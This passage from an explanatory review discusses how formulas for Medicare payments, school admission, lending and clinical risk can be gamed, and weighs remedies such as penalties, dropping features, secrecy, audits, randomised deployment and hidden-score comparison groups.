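A government that runs a large payment system can seldom rebuild its formula from scratch. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, study a policymaker who can choose only which features to include and how strong a ridge penalty to apply to all of them. The policymaker fits the formula to clean records and publishes it, and insurers then alter the features. Some features are harder to alter than others, but each is equally hard for every insurer. The policymaker aims to minimise squared error after the insurers respond.

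The paper's first theorem shows that these two choices leave some error that a free choice of constant and weights would remove, because neither lowers the formula's constant to allow for inflated features. In the example above, lowering the constant by 1 removed all the error, but shrinking the weight can only reduce it to 0.56. The extra error is small if the features that predict best are hard to manipulate.

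The second theorem concerns how close a particular set of features can come to this limit with the best penalty. The remaining gap is at most

predictive loss − manipulability gain + heterogeneity gap.

- The predictive loss is the information in the dropped features that the remaining ones cannot supply.
- The manipulability gain is the reduction in error from having less manipulation to cope with.
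- The heterogeneity gap arises because a single penalty shrinks all the weights by the same rule. If some features are far easier to manipulate than others, a penalty strong enough for them is too strong for the rest.

A feature that is very easy to manipulate can therefore be worth keeping. Suppose the feature in the example becomes four times as easy to manipulate, so that c is 1. With its full weight of 2, the squared error after people respond is 16. Dropping the feature reduces the error to 4, but keeping it with a weight of 0.84 reduces the error to about 1.8. Dropping it is better if another feature carries nearly the same information and is harder to manipulate, or if penalizing this feature enough would ruin the weights on the others.

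Kaur and colleagues tested this on simulated data for 5,000 Medicare members, based on survey answers that payment incentives had not influenced. They took CMS's published weights as the true cost of each condition and used published differences in coding to estimate how easily insurers could inflate each one. The data included 30 of the 115 conditions in the payment formula. A formula with 25 of these and a suitable penalty had about 40 per cent less error after manipulation than a ridge formula with all 30.

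The formula with 25 conditions also did better than one that followed other researchers' recommendation to exclude the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to intensive coding. Six of those groups appeared in the data, and the formula with 25 conditions kept all six. The error was lowest with 20 conditions, but hardly higher with 25. The result is evidence against excluding diagnoses just because insurers code them heavily, which is one reason CMS has given for its own exclusions.

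The 40 per cent figure may not hold for real insurers. The researchers generated the spending data themselves and assumed that insurers respond exactly as the model predicts. People in Kenya did not respond exactly as predicted. Real insurers also differ widely in how intensively they code.

Shrinking weights is nonetheless safer than correcting the constant when the policymaker is unsure how easy manipulation is. In one of the paper's examples, the correct weight is 1, and using it would inflate scores by 0.5 to 2.5 points. A policymaker who subtracts the midpoint, 1.5, could still be off by 1 point, which gives a squared error of 1. Halving the weight and leaving the constant alone gives a squared error of at most 0.64.

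In *A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas*, Andriola, Ellis and colleagues (2024) took the more direct approach of excluding diagnoses that experts distrusted. Clinicians and health policy experts looked for vague or easily manipulated codes, rating 3,150 groups of diagnoses from 0 (no concerns about letting them affect payment) to 5 (serious concerns). An algorithm then used almost 66 million person-years of data to build a formula that predicts the spending of privately insured Americans under 65. The formula pays only for the most serious condition among related ones, so an insurer gains nothing by adding milder codes. The table gives each formula's R², the share of variation in spending it explains.

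| Diagnoses used | R² |
|---|---|
| All | 0.539 |
| All except the 12% rated 4 or 5 | 0.535 |
| Only those rated 0 | 0.469 |
| Those in the existing formula for the insurance marketplaces | 0.428 |

Excluding the most doubtful 12 per cent of diagnoses caused what Kaur and colleagues would call a tiny predictive loss, presumably because other diagnoses carried the same information. Excluding every diagnosis that raised any concern, nearly half of them, caused a considerable loss, so the two papers are compatible.

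The new formula also paid more fairly for rare diseases. For people with a diagnosis found in fewer than 1 in 10,000, the marketplace formula underestimated spending by an average of $1,927, and the new one overestimated it by $73. The comparison somewhat favors the new formula, though, because it uses 624 numbers and the marketplace formula uses 166. More importantly, Andriola and colleagues measured R² on claims from before any insurer could respond to the formula. Their results therefore show that the exclusions reduce accuracy only slightly, but don't measure how much gaming the exclusions would prevent.

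### What stricter rules cost honest people

A decision-maker can also counter manipulation by raising the score people need to be accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures how this affects qualified people. It defines a rule's social burden as the average effort or money they would have to spend to meet it.

In the school example, qualified families have at least 60 books, each extra book costs 0.1, and no family will buy more than 19. Suppose the qualified families are spread evenly between 60 and 99 books.

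| Books required | Unqualified families who get in | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Those with 41 to 59 books | 0 |
| 70 | Those with 51 to 59 books | 0.14 |
| 79 | None | 0.48 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off in this table holds generally, provided that more promising features are always harder to reach. If a rule is more accurate after people respond than the rule that ignores gaming, it also imposes a larger burden. Earlier work had mostly recommended the most accurate rule, which here requires 79 books. Milli and colleagues argue that a rule between that one and the rule that ignores gaming will often be better. Requiring 70 books, for example, shuts out more than half of the unqualified families at less than a third of the burden.

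The burden can fall hardest on disadvantaged people, and the difference between groups grows as the rule gets stricter. If books cost poorer families twice as much, their burden is 0.28 at 70 books and 0.95 at 79. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) cites a finding that subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can leave that group worse off. This could happen, for example, if the school raises its requirement because books have become cheaper.

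A ridge penalty reduces the effort people put into manipulation, because lower weights give them less to gain from it. Developers still tend to choose too weak a penalty. Hennessy and Goodhart show that someone who counted this wasted effort as well as the prediction error would choose a stronger one.

### Secrecy, randomisation and several measures

Hiding a formula makes it harder to game, as the Kenyan experiment showed. Manheim thinks secrecy is most useful when people understand the goal and the evaluator changes the measure after each use, as teachers do with exam questions. But a lender uses one formula for thousands of decisions and may have to explain its scores. Gamba and Hennesy quote the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, which says regulated markets have a strong requirement for explanations.

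Secrecy can even make predictions worse. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the extra error from hiding a rule instead of publishing it, and give a condition under which this price is positive. If the school requires 79 books but hides the number, and families guess 60, those with 60 to 78 books buy no more and the school rejects them.

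A decision-maker can also reveal part of the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the information it reveals may not rule out the true rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a system that announces a set of possible rules, one of which is real, and chooses the set and the rule together to make its predictions as accurate as possible. The school might announce that it requires between 70 and 79 books.

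Randomisation makes gaming less rewarding because people don't know which features will count. Suppose two features predict equally well and c is 4. If a formula always puts a weight of 2 on the same feature, people inflate their scores by 1 point. If the evaluator instead picks one of the two by lottery after people have acted, each feature has an average weight of 1, so people change each by half as much and scores rise by 0.5. But a fixed weight of 1 on each feature also limits the rise to 0.5, without making anyone's result depend on a lottery. Manheim warns that people may see randomised rewards as unfair and lose the motivation to pursue the real goal.

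Using several measures works much like dividing the weight. Hennessy and Goodhart calculate that averaging two equally gameable models halves the cost of manipulation if the models use entirely different features. This protection disappears if people can game all the measures by the same method. Manheim notes that testing pupils in more subjects does not stop them from cheating. A hospital with software that searches for extra diagnoses could exploit 50 categories almost as easily as one. Each added measure also gives the evaluator more to check, and people may lose track of what they should do.

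Manheim also suggests choosing the measure after people have acted. The evaluator can then drop any component that people gamed, but this also makes favouritism possible. One safeguard is to announce the full list of components in advance and let an independent person decide which to drop.

### Audits and the problems they displace

Audits make false records more expensive, but an insurer that only has to repay its gains still profits unless the auditor catches every case. If it must pay ten times the gain, false diagnoses stop being profitable once the auditor catches one in ten. Audits can also complement a ridge penalty: Kaur and colleagues suggest auditing the features that the law requires a formula to include, so that those features become about as hard to manipulate as the others and a single penalty suits them all.

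Preventing one kind of gaming can encourage another. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hospital in which care teams can exaggerate diagnoses, select patients, delay treatment, vary their effort and decide whom to treat first. When audits stopped teams from exaggerating diagnoses, their tendency to favour simple cases more than doubled. An evaluator who measured only billing accuracy would have missed this and judged the audits successful.

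Bonuses had a similar problem. The simulated hospital's performance score combined health with waiting times, rejected patients and costs. The correlation between this score and patients' true health was already −0.45 with no bonus, and it fell to −0.84 with the largest bonus.

Wang and colleagues then used a language model to search for better rules. The model repeatedly edited short programs that set incentives, capacity and bonuses. The simulator scored each version by the hospital's funds and reputation, with deductions for harms such as upcoding and rejecting patients. The figures below are averages from simulations not used in the search.

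| Rules | Upcoding rate | Rejection rate | Funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-oriented | 0.758 | 0.068 | 7,288 |
| Best rules before the search | 0 | 0.058 | 5,446 |
| Best rules after the search | 0 | 0.033 | 5,481 |

Compared with the profit-oriented rules, the final rules eliminated upcoding, halved rejections and kept three quarters of the funds. But the best of the researchers' starting rules had already eliminated upcoding, so the search mainly reduced rejections. The search failed to find comparable rules when it started only from neutral ones. When the researchers set it to maximise profit alone, upcoding rose to 0.807.

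A more serious limitation is that the search could also edit some of the formulas for how the simulated staff behave, including how strongly coders respond to revenue and audit penalties. Part of the improvement may therefore come from edits to the staff's motives, which no government can make, rather than from better rules. The simulation is more useful for finding side effects that policymakers should measure than for choosing rules.

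### Judging a predictor by its effect on outcomes

A predictor that nobody games can still lead to bad decisions. Most medical risk scores estimate what will happen to a patient under whatever treatment similar patients received in the past. To decide whether to treat a patient, doctors need two estimates, one of the outcome with treatment and one without it. In the radiotherapy example, a predictor that gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50 per cent chance of survival with treatment and 30 per cent without it would have shown doctors that the treatment helped. Both estimates stay correct when the hospital changes whom it treats, as long as the patients and the treatment remain similar.

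Such estimates are hard to obtain. The centre had treated everyone, so its records could not show what happens without radiotherapy. Most hospitals have records of both treated and untreated patients, but doctors often decided whom to treat for reasons they did not write down. If they treated the sickest patients, an effective treatment can look harmful. Developers then need a randomised trial of the treatment or records detailed enough to compare patients who were equally ill.

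Randomised deployment measures the effect of using the predictor. A hospital group could give the scores to a random half of its clinics, then compare outcomes between the two halves for all eligible patients, whatever their scores. In the radiotherapy example, 60 per cent of patients would survive at clinics without the predictor and 50 per cent at clinics with it, even though the predictor's AUC rose.

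A trial that assigned patients individually would need nearly 400 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, and about 9,500 to detect a fall from 60 to 58 per cent. Assigning whole clinics takes more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to be alike. It is often still better, because a doctor who sees scores for some patients may begin to treat the others differently.

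Medicare could test a payment formula the same way, by introducing it in randomly chosen regions. Comparing total spending and members' health would capture the combined effects of upcoding, selection and neglected care, whereas an audit finds only unsupported diagnoses. Manheim likewise recommends assigning different measures to different groups to compare them. But gaming can take years to develop, as it did in Colombia, so a short trial could miss it.

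Randomised deployment shows whether using a predictor helps, but not whether its predictions were right. To check the predictions, the hospital needs a comparison group whose care the predictor has not affected. It can calculate scores for a random sample of patients but hide the scores from doctors, so that these patients receive the usual care. In the example of preventive treatment, high-risk patients had a predicted death rate of 50 per cent, but only 20 per cent died after doctors acted on the scores. If 50 per cent of the high-risk patients with hidden scores died, the prediction was right and the treatment worked. If only 20 per cent died, the prediction was wrong and the extra treatment made no difference. Accuracy among the patients whose doctors saw the scores is the same in both cases. The records of patients with hidden scores can also be used for retraining, because the predictor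 did not influence their treatment.

An insurer still has a reason to add diagnoses when the score is hidden from doctors. Detecting gaming requires a comparison group of people whose records nobody gains by altering, such as the Kenyan participants in the control weeks or the Colombian families in household surveys. Traditional Medicare only partly meets this requirement, because hospitals there also gain from adding diagnoses.

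### Which variants each remedy addresses

The remedies for manipulation mostly address adversarial Goodhart. Randomised deployment and comparison groups can reveal problems that the other remedies miss, but they don't correct anything by themselves.

| Remedy | Addresses | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge or LASSO penalty | Regressional (less fitting to noise) and part of adversarial | Extremal, causal |
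| Fitting that anticipates manipulation | Adversarial, if the developer knows the costs | Regressional, extremal, causal |
| Dropping gameable features | Adversarial | Extremal, causal, and regressional, which may get worse as information is lost |
| Secrecy | Adversarial, until people work out the rule | Regressional, extremal, causal |
| Randomised weights | Adversarial | Regressional, extremal, causal |
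| Several measures | Regressional, if their errors are independent, and adversarial, if they need different kinds of gaming | Extremal, causal |
| Audits | Adversarial, where records are false | Regressional, extremal, causal, and gaming with true records |
| Predicting outcomes under a stated treatment | Causal | Regressional, extremal, adversarial |
| Randomised deployment | Detects the combined harm from all four | The cause of the harm, and gaming that develops later |
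| Comparison group with hidden scores | Detects regressional and extremal errors, and separates them from causal effects | Adversarial, if people still gain by gaming |

None of the remedies for manipulation deals with extremal Goodhart, though Manheim's proposal to set a fixed standard, instead of rewarding ever higher values, comes closest. A hospital that gets its full bonus for reaching a reasonable standard has no reason to push the measure into a range where it no longer reflects good care. But people just short of the standard have a strong reason to cheat, as the crowding below Colombia's cutoff showed.

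### When withholding a score is unethical

Withholding a score is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether using it helps. Giving an untested predictor to every clinic would expose all patients to possible harm, while a trial would expose only half of them. Scarcity is another justification. If a programme has 100 places for 200 equally suitable patients, a lottery deprives no one of care the hospital could otherwise have provided.

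Withholding a score is unethical when there is good evidence that acting on it prevents serious harm and the patients would not otherwise get that help. Suppose trials have shown that a sepsis alert reduces deaths among flagged patients from 20 to 15 per cent. If a hospital hid the alert for 1,000 flagged patients to monitor the predictor's accuracy, about 50 more of them would die. The hospital could instead compare two versions of the alert, or hide it only for patients near the threshold, where doctors doubt that it makes a difference.

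Even a trial that begins in real uncertainty needs an independent committee that can stop it once the benefit or harm is clear. Researchers may also decide in advance to reveal any score that indicates immediate danger. The comparison group then contains no patients with the highest scores, so the hospital cannot use it to learn how accurate the predictor is for those patients.

Lenders never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. They could learn this by approving a random sample of the applicants they would otherwise reject, but anyone who defaulted would be left with a debt and a worse credit record. Making only small loans to applicants just below the cutoff would limit that harm, but lenders would learn little about people with much lower scores.
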